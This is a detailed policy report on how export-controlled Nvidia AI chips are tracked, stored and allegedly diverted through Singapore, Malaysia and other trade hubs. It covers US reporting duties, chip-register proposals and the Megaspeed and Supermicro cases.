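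This approach works best when somebody has deceived a supplier or an official. It seems much less effective against a buyer whose supplier knew the real destination and whose papers in Singapore were accurate.

Singapore's government helps US inspectors. In June 2025 it let BIS check goods and documents at Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company whose sites held fewer processors than it had imported. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered such help again in November 2026, the day after Washington announced its new licence requirement. The Straits Times' *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* also quotes him as saying of chips used in Singapore, "We know exactly how they are deployed within data centres in Singapore itself."

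Wong's assurance covers data centres in Singapore, but not chips in transit or those a Singapore company has sent to Malaysia. Ten days later, Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong acknowledged that the government had no information about some activities outside the country. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore has not confirmed reports of Nvidia shipment halts* (2026), Gan said Singapore was reviewing how to strengthen its monitoring and needed evidence from other governments to act.

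Singapore sees much of what passes through its ten free trade zones. Since March 2024, zone operators have needed a licence, and shipping agents must give cargo information to the zone's cargo handlers, who send it to customs electronically. This information helps officers choose which crates to open, but it doesn't show who will eventually run a server.

Singapore licenses warehouses where imports are free of its goods and services tax. To prevent money laundering, it requires any of these warehouses that store gems, precious metals, art, antiques or watches to identify the people who own or control those goods. The rule does not cover servers, though extending it to them would presumably be simple.

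### How Singapore can be 22% of revenue and 1% of use

Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue, or about $10.2 billion, in the quarter that ended on 27 July 2025. Yet only about 1% of the chips are used there, according to 2025 statistics cited by The Straits Times. Most of the difference has a more ordinary explanation than a huge hidden stockpile or smuggling.

Nvidia was reporting revenue by billing address. If a US cloud company bought 1,000 servers for a data centre in Oregon through a Singapore subsidiary, Nvidia would bill the subsidiary and count the sale as Singapore revenue, even if the servers went from Asia to Oregon without passing through Singapore. Tan told parliament that companies often centralise billing this way and that physical deliveries to Singapore were worth less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue.

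In the July 2025 quarter, 1% of revenue would have been about $460 million. Another $9.7 billion or so was billed to Singapore. Nvidia stated that more than 99% of the controlled data-centre products billed there were for customers based in the United States, as The Straits Times reported in *Nvidia’s CEO probe and Singapore ties*, so the $9.7 billion is not the value of missing chips.

That figure doesn't rule out diversion, though. "Based in the United States" describes Nvidia's customer, who may not be the final user. Dell and Supermicro, for example, are US server makers. If one of them sold a server to a front company, Nvidia's original sale could still be among the 99%.

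Neither percentage includes chips that only pass through Singapore. If Nvidia's customer in Taiwan sells a server to a Malaysian company, and the server is then flown to Hong Kong via Singapore, it adds nothing to Singapore's share of revenue or of use. Wong said on 24 November 2026 that Singapore was looking at companies that reroute chips through it, according to The New Indian Express' *Singapore working with US on rerouted chips*.

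In November 2025 Nvidia began to report revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters instead of by billing address, according to IBTimes UK's *Two of NVIDIA's Top US Partners*. The change attributed an extra $7.9 billion of 2024 billings to customers headquartered in China. The headquarters location matters more to the US licensing test than the billing address, but Nvidia cautions that it may differ from both the end user's location and the place of delivery.

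### Malaysia's permits and planned disclosures

Malaysia has gone further than Singapore in one respect. Since July 2025 it has required a permit to export US high-performance AI chips or move them through the country. The Decoder's *Malaysia tightens grip on US AI chip shipments* describes this as effectively an extension of US export controls, but Malaysia issues the permits under its own law, and they cover chips leaving or passing through the country. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) quotes the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, as saying in November 2026 that he couldn't see which law to use against a company that bought chips for its own data centres.

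This left a way to avoid the permit requirement. Johari said that people had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported graphics processing units (GPUs, the type of chip that includes Nvidia's AI processors) and then re-exported them, according to Malaysiakini's *政府将立法监管数据中心，研究取缔管制晶片再出口* (2026). The imports looked like ordinary purchases for local use. Anyone who sent such chips abroad after July 2025 needed a permit, but the authorities had no regular way to detect that the chips had left the country.

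On 12 November 2026 the Malaysian minister Johari announced that data centres would have to disclose how many GPUs they import and how much electricity they use. The government also wants to know who operates each facility and where it is. The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) reports that the rules are not yet law and that officials expect to put the bill before parliament in 2027. It also reports that the disclosures will cover only GPUs subject to US export controls.

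The ministry does not yet have details of the operators' Chinese customers, and many operators may not either. In a colocation centre, the operator supplies the building, power and cooling, while tenants bring their own machines and may rent them out. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary was such a tenant and brought in its own servers, according to *Govt Urges Transparency From NVIDIA Regarding Its Corporate Partners*, an article on the Malaysian technology site Lowyat.NET. A duty that applies only to operators could miss these imports unless tenants must report to the operators.

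Electricity figures are a rough check on the import figures. Tom's Hardware, in *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*, argues that nobody can accurately count a site's GPUs from its power use. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, but its consumption varies with its workload, and the rest of the server and the cooling also use power.

Suppose an operator has declared 10,000 H100s and 1,000 of them are missing. At full power, all 10,000 chips would draw 7 megawatts and the missing ones would account for 0.7 of that, a shortfall that could easily be due to a month of lighter use. If all 10,000 were missing, the authorities would almost certainly notice. They still couldn't tell from electricity use whether the chips were in crates next door or in China, because neither stored nor smuggled servers draw power at the declared site. They would have to inspect in person, and Johari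 has not said whether the authorities will inspect sites or collect serial numbers.

The disclosure rules, as Johari has described them, also concern data centres. A distributor that has servers in a Malaysian free trade zone but no buyer yet doesn't operate a data centre, so the rules may not require it to disclose anything.

Malaysia has asked others for the information it lacks. Johari said on 18 November that the government had received no evidence of re-exports that broke US rules and wanted to see the shipping manifests (CNA, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*). He has also urged Nvidia to be open about which companies buy its chips. This request is reasonable, because Malaysian officials could compare a list of buyers with their customs records.

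### Hong Kong, Taiwan and mainland China

Hong Kong is a free port that charges no duty on most imports, so a trader there has little tax reason to use a bonded warehouse and can keep servers in an ordinary private one. Hong Kong requires licences for goods listed in its Import and Export (Strategic Commodities) Regulations, but it does not enforce other countries' unilateral sanctions. Its customs officials may therefore have a record that a server arrived but no reason to ask whether BIS had licensed the shipment.

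Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act explicitly covers storage. Certain strategic goods bound for restricted areas need a permit to pass through Taiwan's ports or to enter a bonded warehouse, logistics centre or free trade zone there. Taiwan decides which goods and destinations this covers, so its list may differ from the US one. Taiwan is also unusual because TSMC makes the chips there, which gives the government a chance to control them before they reach any other hub.

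China has more than 171 free trade zones, which CITES describes as special control areas within China's customs jurisdiction. Companies need Chinese permits to move goods that China controls between the zones and other countries, but Chinese customs have no duty to enforce US limits on sales to China. The United States considers a server in a bonded zone in Shanghai to have already reached China.

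### What trade records can show

Researchers can sometimes find suspicious shipments without help from these governments. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used Southeast Asian trade data to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total.

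The chips included A100s and H100s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. Some went from Taiwan to Vietnam, where chip-testing plants provide a plausible reason for the shipment, and then to Hong Kong. Two companies dominated the imports there. One, Profit New Limited, traded $8.7 million worth in a single day in March 2025, shortly before the United States tightened its controls. If C4ADS's total includes all of that trade, that day accounts for about 65% of the value it found in three years of records.

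Some of the most valuable shipments had no figures for cost, insurance, freight or weight, and some declared values were suspiciously round. Invoices for servers seldom come to an exact round sum, so somebody may have invented these values or estimated them carelessly. The $13.4 million figure depends on the declarations, so it may be inaccurate.

It is also a small amount. A recent US indictment describes a shipment of 27 servers worth about $7.6 million, or roughly $281,000 each. At that price, $13.4 million would buy 48 servers. Megaspeed alone imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, more than 300 times as much. (Tom's Hardware presents the $4.6 billion as chips that went to China, but C4ADS gives it as the company's total imports.)

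C4ADS considers its figures almost certainly too low because it counted only chips explicitly named in the records. A seizure in Malaysia shows how much this method could miss. Outlook India reports that in October 2026, customs officers at Kuala Lumpur airport found 30 servers with advanced AI chips that the exporter had allegedly declared as electronic components. The servers were worth about $12.1 million, nearly as much as all 50 shipments in the study. If they had left under that description, a search of trade records for Nvidia chips would probably have missed them.

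Company names can be as uninformative as descriptions of the goods. All Eyes on Wagner's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025), an earlier investigation of A100 shipments, describes a case involving a freight forwarder and a supplier the researchers could not identify. They had a Chengdu address for the Chinese buyer but couldn't find the company.

Trade data is even weaker evidence about storage, because it records movements. On 12 October 2026 a Chinese reseller, Runli, advertised 80 servers with eight Nvidia B300 chips each. It claimed they were in Malaysia and it could send them through Hong Kong to Russia, according to TechRadar's *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia* (2026). The research company WireScreen, which found the advertisements, also found records of Runli shipping semiconductors and servers to Russia.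 The records did not identify the maker of the processors, and WireScreen could not confirm that any shipment contained restricted Nvidia chips. The 640 chips may be in a Malaysian warehouse, or Runli may have advertised stock it did not have.

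## Who has to report a chip, and does anyone have to report one in storage?

US rules impose no general duty to report a chip in storage. Companies must file a report when they send chips out of the United States and, since November 2026, after some sales and shipments abroad. Between those events, a chip can sit in its box for years without anyone having to tell the US government.

### The export filing

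A company that exports goods from the United States normally files Electronic Export Information in the Automated Export System, a government database. The filing lists the parties and the goods' description, quantity, value and destination. It is due two hours before scheduled departure for air freight and 24 hours before loading for sea freight. Shipments worth up to $2,500 are often exempt, but JD Supra reports that the exemption does not cover the ".z" entries on the control list. These entries cover products, such as many servers, that are classified under another heading but contain controlled chips or match their performance.

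Goods leaving a US bonded warehouse or foreign trade zone for another country count as exports. The eCFR's *Purpose and definitions* (2026) includes them in the export statistics on the same terms as goods from an ordinary factory. A distributor that sends 100 servers from a zone in Texas to Germany therefore has to report the shipment.

Goods that cross the United States under a customs bond from one foreign country to another generally need no export filing. US customs tracks them through their bond papers instead. Some other goods in transit do need a filing, and a Census Bureau rule of August 2025 made more parties responsible for it, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Census to Make More Parties Responsible for Export Filings of InTransit Shipments* (2025). The bureau also decided to collect the country of origin, but left the details to a future rule.

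The filing doesn't reliably show where a chip ends up. The exporter must give the country of ultimate destination, which the regulations define as the place where the goods are to be consumed, processed, manufactured or stored, as far as the exporter knows at the time. The "ultimate consignee" may be the purchaser. An exporter that ships unsold servers to a distributor's warehouse in Malaysia can truthfully name Malaysia and the distributor, and a sale to a buyer in Jakarta six months later doesn't make the filing false.

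A larger gap is that the system covers only goods leaving the United States, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands. If a server maker in Taiwan ships directly to Singapore, nobody files anything in the system, even though the chips are still subject to US export rules.

### Other reports to BIS

BIS also collects reports under Part 743 of its regulations. Lexaris' *15 CFR Part 743* lists the sections in force in August 2026, including those on thermal cameras, conventional arms, and chips that factories produce for certain "authorized" designers. No section title concerns idle stock.

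The eCFR's *High performance computers* (2026) is a partial precedent for tracking AI hardware. It requires exporters who ship certain powerful computers to a defined group of countries to report to BIS afterward. But this report too is about a shipment, and the rule doesn't require the buyer to report later whether it has switched the computer on.

### Conditions for selling H200-class chips to China

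A company that wants to sell chips of roughly the H200's class to China under the January 2026 policy has to give the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) much more information. BIS says the applicant must state how many units it has shipped to US customers, describe the physical security at the Chinese site, and provide the buyer's procedures for screening customers. If the buyer will rent out the chips, the applicant must also list the intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

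An independent laboratory with headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the deal must test every shipment before it leaves the country. It may test a representative sample from each batch. It confirms that the chips are no faster than the application claims, and that their memory and connections are within the stated limits.

The testing must take place in the "customs territory of the United States". Goods in a US foreign trade zone have not yet entered that territory, so a laboratory inside a zone may not qualify. If it doesn't, an exporter of chips made in Taiwan would have to bring them into the customs territory before sending them to China.

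The policy also applies only to exports from the United States. BIS still presumes denial for reexports, so a trader with 500 H200s in a Singapore warehouse is unlikely to get a licence to send them to Shanghai, even if an identical batch could go there from California.

All these duties apply before export. BIS may check the applicant's statements by any method it considers appropriate. The rule does not require the Chinese buyer to report installing the chips, but BIS can attach reporting conditions to an individual licence. Without such a condition, the buyer could leave the chips in crates for a year without having to report anything to BIS.

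### The monthly report for five countries

The November 2026 rule created a report, in section 743.10, for some chips that never enter the United States. Suppliers must file it monthly to use the licence exclusion for US-headquartered recipients in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

The report is due on the first business day of the month after the transaction, which is 4 January 2027 for any transaction in December 2026. According to the National Law Review, the supplier must name the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination and any further end users. It must also give the product's name, stock code, control-list entry and TPP, along with the quantity and date.

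Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) assigns the reporting duty to recipients in its opening summary but to the exporter in its detailed account. Morrison Foerster likewise says that the exporter, reexporter or transferor must report. BIS has posted filing instructions and warns that they may change.

A stored chip is covered if somebody ships or sells it. Suppose a US cloud company receives 1,000 servers in Malaysia in December and puts 600 of them in a warehouse. The supplier reports all 1,000. The cloud company doesn't have to report that the 600 are idle, or that it has moved them to another Malaysian warehouse for the same use. But if it sends them to its own data centre in Singapore, it becomes a reexporter and has to report the move to keep the exclusion.

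Adding up these reports would also count resold servers twice. If the cloud company resells 200 of its servers in Malaysia to another American firm, it reports those 200, and BIS then has reports of 1,200 servers when only 1,000 exist. BIS can correct this by subtracting the 200 from the first buyer's holdings, because the reports name both parties. That becomes difficult after several resales in mixed lots, because the required details don't include serial numbers.

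### What a seller must find out from a data centre

The worldwide data-centre control also requires sellers to collect information on how a foreign data centre checks its customers, and to be able to show it to BIS. Those checks must cover direct and indirect ownership or control. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that BIS wants to stop Chinese companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings or spinoffs. If the data centre doesn't answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use.

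The seller keeps these records and produces them when BIS asks, so BIS doesn't automatically receive a list of every data centre's customers. The normal retention period for export records is five years. Traders have the same duty as manufacturers, so a distributor that has stored servers for two years must still make these inquiries when it sells them to a data centre.

Operators need to know how much computing power their restricted customers use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that the rule does not make clear whether to add together the use of separate restricted customers. An operator renting 400 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese companies would be over the 12,000,000 TPP threshold if their use is combined, but well under it if each company is counted separately. A cautious operator will presumably combine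 them.

To use the exemption for commercial recommender systems, a supplier must tell BIS who the customer is, how much TPP it receives and what checks the supplier made. A stored chip provides no computing power, so this reporting requirement doesn't apply until somebody plans to run the chip.

### Which events somebody has to report

The table sets out the general US duties in December 2026. An individual licence may add others.

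| Event | Who must tell whom | How soon | Is a chip left in its box covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale to a foreign data centre | The data centre gives the seller details of its customer checks; the seller gives them to BIS if asked | Before shipment | Yes |
| Export from the United States | The exporter or its agent files in the Automated Export System | Two hours before departure by air; 24 hours before loading by sea | Yes |
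| Shipment from another country to a US-headquartered company in one of the five countries | The supplier reports to BIS | First business day of the next month | Yes |
| Arrival abroad | No US report; the importer follows local customs law | Set by local law | Usually, when the importer declares the goods |
| Storage with the same owner and purpose | Nobody | No deadline | No |
| Resale within one of the five countries | The seller reports to BIS if the buyer is US-headquartered; otherwise it normally applies for a licence | First business day of the next month; before the sale if it needs a licence | Yes |
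| Installation for the declared purpose | Nobody | No deadline | No |
| Change of customer that takes restricted use above 12,000,000 TPP | The party making the change applies to BIS for a licence | Before the change | No, because nobody can use it |
| Scrapping | Nobody | No deadline | No |

Suppliers that ship chips without a licence must give the recipient a notice about later uses. This notice doesn't reveal storage either, because the recipient doesn't have to reply or say where the chips are.

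BIS considered storage in its May 2026 guidance on foreign subsidiaries, *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), but did not add a reporting requirement. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), the guidance did not require genuine data-centre operators to stop using, storing, disposing of or servicing their chips. This assurance lasts until BIS gives further notice.

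Some chips may never appear in a routine report to the US government. If a Taiwanese server maker ships 5,000 H100s to a German company for its own use in Germany, the server maker makes no US export filing, normally needs no licence and doesn't have to file a monthly report. A count of the world's chips based only on US reports would therefore miss all 5,000. The server maker should have records of the German data centre's customer checks, but BIS would have to know about the sale to ask for them. Taiwanese and German customs would also have records of the shipment.

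### Reports that the United States dropped or never introduced

US rules came closer to counting stored chips under the Data Center Validated End User authorisation, a programme for trusted data centres that BIS created in 2024 and expanded through the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. An approved company could receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. In return, it accepted inspections and, before the first export, had to certify how it would use the chips. Anyone reexporting chips to approved companies had to send BIS those companies' names and addresses (Export Compliance Daily, 2024).

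The Diffusion Rule added limits on where the largest participants could put their chips. In the text that CustomsMobile (2026) reproduces, a company with worldwide approval could transfer or install no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the United States and 18 allies, and no more than 7% in any single country outside that group. US companies also had to keep at least half of their total in the United States, measured on set reporting dates.

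These percentages applied to the chips a company owned, whether or not it was running them. A company with 100,000 H100s could send at most 7,000 to Malaysia. If it had sent 8,000 and left them all in a warehouse, it would still have exceeded the limit. To prove compliance, the company would have needed an inventory that included chips in storage.

The programme was voluntary, so it would not have revealed the stock of anyone who did not join. The November 2026 rule removed it along with most of the unenforced Diffusion Rule. An older, more general validated end-user programme remains.

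Another plan concerned large computing clusters in American hands. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that acquired, developed or possessed one, including its location and computing power. In September 2024 BIS proposed to collect such reports every quarter. The threshold was 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, and the machines also had to be connected by a very fast network. At the H100's advertised 8-bit speed, that is

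10<sup>20</sup> ÷ (1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup>) ≈ 50,500 chips.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before BIS had made the rule final. Even under a final rule, a company with 100,000 H100s in crates would not have had to report them as a cluster, because they were not connected. The rule would have helped identify who could soon train a very large model, but it would have missed chips stored for later installation.

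### Paying insiders to report

Without a duty to report stored chips, the authorities depend partly on tips from people who have seen them, such as warehouse staff, freight agents and former employees of a reseller. Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act in April 2025 to encourage such tips. If it becomes law, the bill will set up a whistleblower programme at BIS, pay informants 10 to 30% of the fines that result from their information, and protect them from retaliation by their employers.

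An informant would earn between $5 million and $15 million from a $50 million fine, a large sum for a warehouse manager who notices that somebody has replaced the labels on 200 servers. The reward probably costs the government little, because it comes from fines the government might never have imposed otherwise.

The reward depends on a fine, and a front company with no assets abroad may never pay one. Its employees know that. A tip about idle chips also earns nothing by itself, because storing them is lawful. The informant needs evidence of a false declaration or an unlicensed sale. Rewards could therefore expose some hidden stores, but they can't provide a count.

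### Proposals for a chip register

Researchers have proposed a register of AI chips as a more systematic solution. *AI Chip Smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023) recommends one to counter smuggling, and *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) suggests an international version. Makers, sellers and resellers would report transfers, and each chip would have a unique identifier.

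In a typical registry design, the manufacturer enters a chip's serial number when the chip leaves the factory. The seller and buyer each confirm every later sale, and the last owner reports when it scraps the chip. If a chip turns up in the wrong country, investigators can look up its serial number and start with the last registered owner. With the current reports, they would first have to reconstruct the chain of sales from invoices.

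A register that recorded only transfers would still contain little information about storage. A chip bought in 2026 and never resold would have the same entry whether it was running, in a crate or already in China under a false name. To close this gap, owners would also have to declare their holdings periodically, for example every six months, and state which chips were in storage and where. Inspectors would need to check some of those declarations. The Chip Security Act, a separate bill, addresses the same problem with technical checks of a chip's location.

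The first objection is cost, though filing itself should be cheap. BIS estimates that an electronic export filing takes three minutes. If a million servers were each sold three times, with one such filing per sale, the filings would take 150,000 hours. At $100 an hour, that is $15 million, or $15 per server, and a server can cost about $281,000. Three minutes is probably optimistic for a first filing, and the estimate leaves out the larger expense of employing people to investigate discrepancies and visit warehouses. The government could limit that expense by checking a random sample.

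Confidentiality is harder to deal with. A complete register would show which companies were about to expand, and a thief could use it to find warehouses full of valuable hardware. Supporters can reply that BIS already receives buyers' names, products and quantities in the monthly reports it requires, and that US law restricts the disclosure of export licence information. The government could also publish only national totals and keep the entries secret. Secrecy would protect companies reasonably well from competitors, but not from hackers, for whom one database of everyone's chips would be a better target than hundreds of separate company records.

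It also may not satisfy foreign owners. A German or Malaysian company might object more to the US government seeing its inventory than to its competitors seeing it. Each country could keep its own register and answer questions about particular serial numbers. That would protect more information, but a smuggler could look for a country that kept poor records.

Resale also creates practical problems. Owners lease servers, pledge them to banks, break them up for parts and send faulty boards back for repair. When a company goes bankrupt, a liquidator may sell its hardware in mixed lots. A register can handle most of this as vehicle registers do, by recording the owner separately from whoever has the item and letting repairers replace one number with another. Requiring both parties to confirm a sale would also reveal many honest mistakes, because the two entries would disagree.

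A register would not stop a front company from registering a purchase, sending the servers to China and continuing to declare that they are in a warehouse in Johor. But the company would have to make a false statement every six months, and an inspector could disprove it by opening the crates. Today, an owner that says nothing about its stored chips breaks no general reporting rule.

Chips already sold would be the hardest to include in a register. Manufacturers have many of the serial numbers and know who first bought the chips, but may not know about later buyers. Lawful owners could register their chips during an amnesty, but buyers of smuggled chips would have little reason to, so the register would be most reliable for chips made after it began.

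## How have chips gone missing between sale and data centre?

In most known cases, somebody allegedly lied about who would receive the chips. Storage played a smaller part, either by giving people a place to relabel hardware or by leaving officials unable to tell whether crates were waiting for a data centre or for a flight to China. Neither prosecutors nor reporters describe a bonded warehouse or free trade zone as part of any case below.

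US prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations into the smuggling of semiconductors worth billions of dollars. The Commerce and Justice departments gave these totals on 16 November 2026 in a joint statement about Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company whose sites held far fewer chips than it had imported. The statement announced no charges against Megaspeed (Legal 500, *The Megaspeed Investigation*, 2026).

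### Megaspeed's unopened boxes

Megaspeed was formed in 2023, when 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state-backed investors, split off its Singapore operation. Under the US headquarters test, Megaspeed could buy advanced Nvidia chips without a licence only if it was no longer Chinese. Nvidia looked into who owned Megaspeed and concluded that it belonged entirely to a company outside China.

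The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025) reports, from Malaysian trade records, that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, received more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia hardware between June 2024 and June 2025, worth nearly $2 billion. Most of the hardware came from a Californian subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on a US trade blacklist. The address on the shipping papers was only the registered address, where reporters found a run-down shopfront outside Kuala Lumpur with a construction company's sign. The servers were bound for data centres elsewhere.

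US officials became suspicious because Megaspeed was buying so much. In September 2024 BIS sent an official to Megaspeed's data centre at Sedenak Tech Park in Johor, Malaysia, where the Nvidia hardware was still in boxes. This worried the officials because a company can show an inspector boxed hardware and then ship it elsewhere. People familiar with the inspection told The New York Times that officials suspected, without conclusive evidence, that some of the chips had gone to China.

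Boxes alone are weak evidence, since almost any new data centre has some. A second visit a few months later would have been more informative if the inspectors had recorded the servers' serial numbers during the first visit. If they had then found the same servers running, the suspicion would have been wrong.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that Megaspeed had been "unwilling" to let Nvidia's own staff inspect certain boxes during a site visit. *Jensen Huang says Nvidia blacklisted Megaspeed because it wouldn't open some boxes* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Nvidia's general counsel then put Megaspeed on a list of companies that Nvidia would not sell to. Huang dated this decision to July 2025, but the joint statement dates it to June.

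Nvidia continued to defend Megaspeed publicly. After another visit in October 2025, a spokesman said that Nvidia employees had "found no evidence of diversion" and that Megaspeed was running a small commercial cloud. That may have been literally true, but it is weak evidence against diversion if the employees still hadn't seen inside every box.

Huang's position has since changed. On 1 December 2026 he told members of the House that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. At a Senate hearing two days later, he said he wanted to "get to the bottom" of the reports, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang says Nvidia wants to 'get to the bottom'*. He also told senators he believed that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. Many lawmakers distrust his account, partly because he had a relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive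 who is not related to him.

The Justice Department has subpoenaed Nvidia in its smuggling investigations. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said investigators do not regard Nvidia as a target.

Nvidia's ban did not stop deliveries either. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg found $787 million of later imports. Megaspeed bought its machines from server makers, so some of the later deliveries may have come from stock that Nvidia had already sold to them. If so, storage did matter here, because a manufacturer's ban has little effect on servers already in another company's warehouse.

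### Buying more chips than a data centre can run

Megaspeed had imported 136,000 processors for $4.6 billion by November 2025, and about 50,000 of them (37%) are missing from its sites. More than half of the imports were from the recent Blackwell series, according to Thairath Online.

Investigators can look for such a gap without entering a building. They estimate how many chips the buyer's data centres have enough electrical power to run, then compare that number with customs records. US officials noticed such a mismatch at Megaspeed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*.

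Suppose each Blackwell chip needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling. The missing 50,000 would then need

50,000 × 2 kW = 100 megawatts.

A data centre that size is hard to hide. If Megaspeed had neither built nor rented one, it can't have been running the chips.

The company might still have owned the chips. A growing cloud company has good reasons to buy chips before it has room for them, because chips have been scarce and construction often runs late. If it waited until each hall was ready, it might lose the chips to a competitor. On any given day, most fast-growing operators have probably bought more chips than their data centres can hold.

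Megaspeed's building plans give this explanation some support. The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed's unit* reports that Megaspeed agreed, through another subsidiary, MSFusion, to buy 52.54 acres in Johor for a proposed data centre. The seller issued a default notice in August 2026 over 225.9 million ringgit in unpaid instalments, and received the money the following month. The article also reports that another operator, Bridge Data Centres, had earmarked 68.4 megawatts for Megaspeed, enough to run about 34,000 chips at 2 kilowatts each.

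But Bridge told its lenders in February 2026 that it had given the 68.4 megawatts to a different cloud company. Megaspeed may have had trouble paying for the space, or it may no longer have had the chips to fill it. If it still had the chips, it needed somewhere else to put them.

The innocent explanation becomes less convincing the longer the gap lasts, because idle chips earn no rent and lose value as newer models appear. At Megaspeed's average import value of about $34,000 per processor, 50,000 processors cost about $1.7 billion. A gap of three months is unremarkable, but after a year the owner should be able to explain it, or at least let someone count the chips.

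Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It said in December 2025 that BIS, Nvidia and Malaysia's trade ministry had inspected its sites over the previous six months and found no evidence of illicit transfers. In November 2026 it hired a US law firm to inventory all its processors. Megaspeed has not disclosed how many it owns or what BIS examined, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

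The Malaysian ministry disputes part of this, saying on 13 November 2026 that Speedmatrix "has never been cleared" of wrongdoing and that the ministry was working with customs to find out whether any of the chips had left the country. Speedmatrix had not needed a permit to import them. The Korea Times' *Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* (2026) reports that authorities in Singapore suspect that servers declared as exports to Malaysia went elsewhere. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, has said there is no evidence that Megaspeed's hardware left Malaysia.

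### One rack in Shanghai

At least one restricted system that first went to Malaysia has turned up in China, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre. The Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte traced the rack's serial numbers to a Malaysian customer that it had sent the rack to as a sample in late 2025. Gigabyte said it had obtained every permit it needed and had made the customer sign an agreement not to resell to restricted destinations.

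The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) adds that financing documents link the rack to a Shanghai facility associated with Alice Huang. But Gigabyte has not named its customer, so it is unclear whether the rack's chips are among those missing from Megaspeed. Even if they are, they would account for 72 out of 50,000.

Investigators quickly traced the rack to a buyer by its serial numbers, but only after somebody had found it. Nobody could have learned from the serial numbers that the rack had left Malaysia. It left even though the customer had signed the agreement.

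### Does the Megaspeed blacklisting have any force?

On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, its main trade blacklist. Suppliers now need a licence to send them anything subject to the EAR, and BIS is likely to refuse one. One of the six, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to the Chinese technology company Alibaba and had a financial arrangement with Speedmatrix, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*.

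The government can list a company without proving a crime. BIS said that Megaspeed and six affiliates posed a significant risk of diverting advanced computing products, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. The listing took effect at once, but shipments already in transit had 30 days to arrive. Critics complained mostly about how long the listing took. Commerce had been investigating since 2024, and Senator Pete Ricketts wrote that it still had to explain the delay, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal*.

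Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argues that the Commerce Department's listing of Megaspeed will have essentially no effect on the company's ability to buy Nvidia's AI chips. TSMC makes most of those chips in Taiwan, and the department left out "Footnote 4", a designation that extends a listing to more foreign-made goods. The department had applied it to Chinese companies it blacklisted over similar concerns.

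Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* seems to give the better reading. These chips are already subject to the EAR under the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing, so Megaspeed needs a licence for them even without Footnote 4. BIS would have decided Megaspeed's applications case by case under the November rule for Malaysia and Singapore, but because of the listing it will now presume denial.

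McGuire's criticism is stronger for other equipment, because Megaspeed may still be able to buy some foreign-made networking chips and less powerful processors that fall outside the EAR. It is unclear whether Commerce meant to allow these purchases.

The listing restricts what others may supply to Megaspeed, so the dispute has little to do with chips the company already owns. Malaysia's response could affect those chips more. Its trade ministry said it would advise data-centre operators not to provide space or services to the seven companies. If the operators comply, Megaspeed may have to move working servers from their halls into storage, where they would be harder to monitor.

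### Supermicro and the 2,107 servers

In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people, including Supermicro's co-founder Wally Liaw, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia-equipped servers to China (Axios, *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand*). Prosecutors say the servers went through a sham company in Southeast Asia and that some of the equipment later travelled to China in unmarked boxes (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*).

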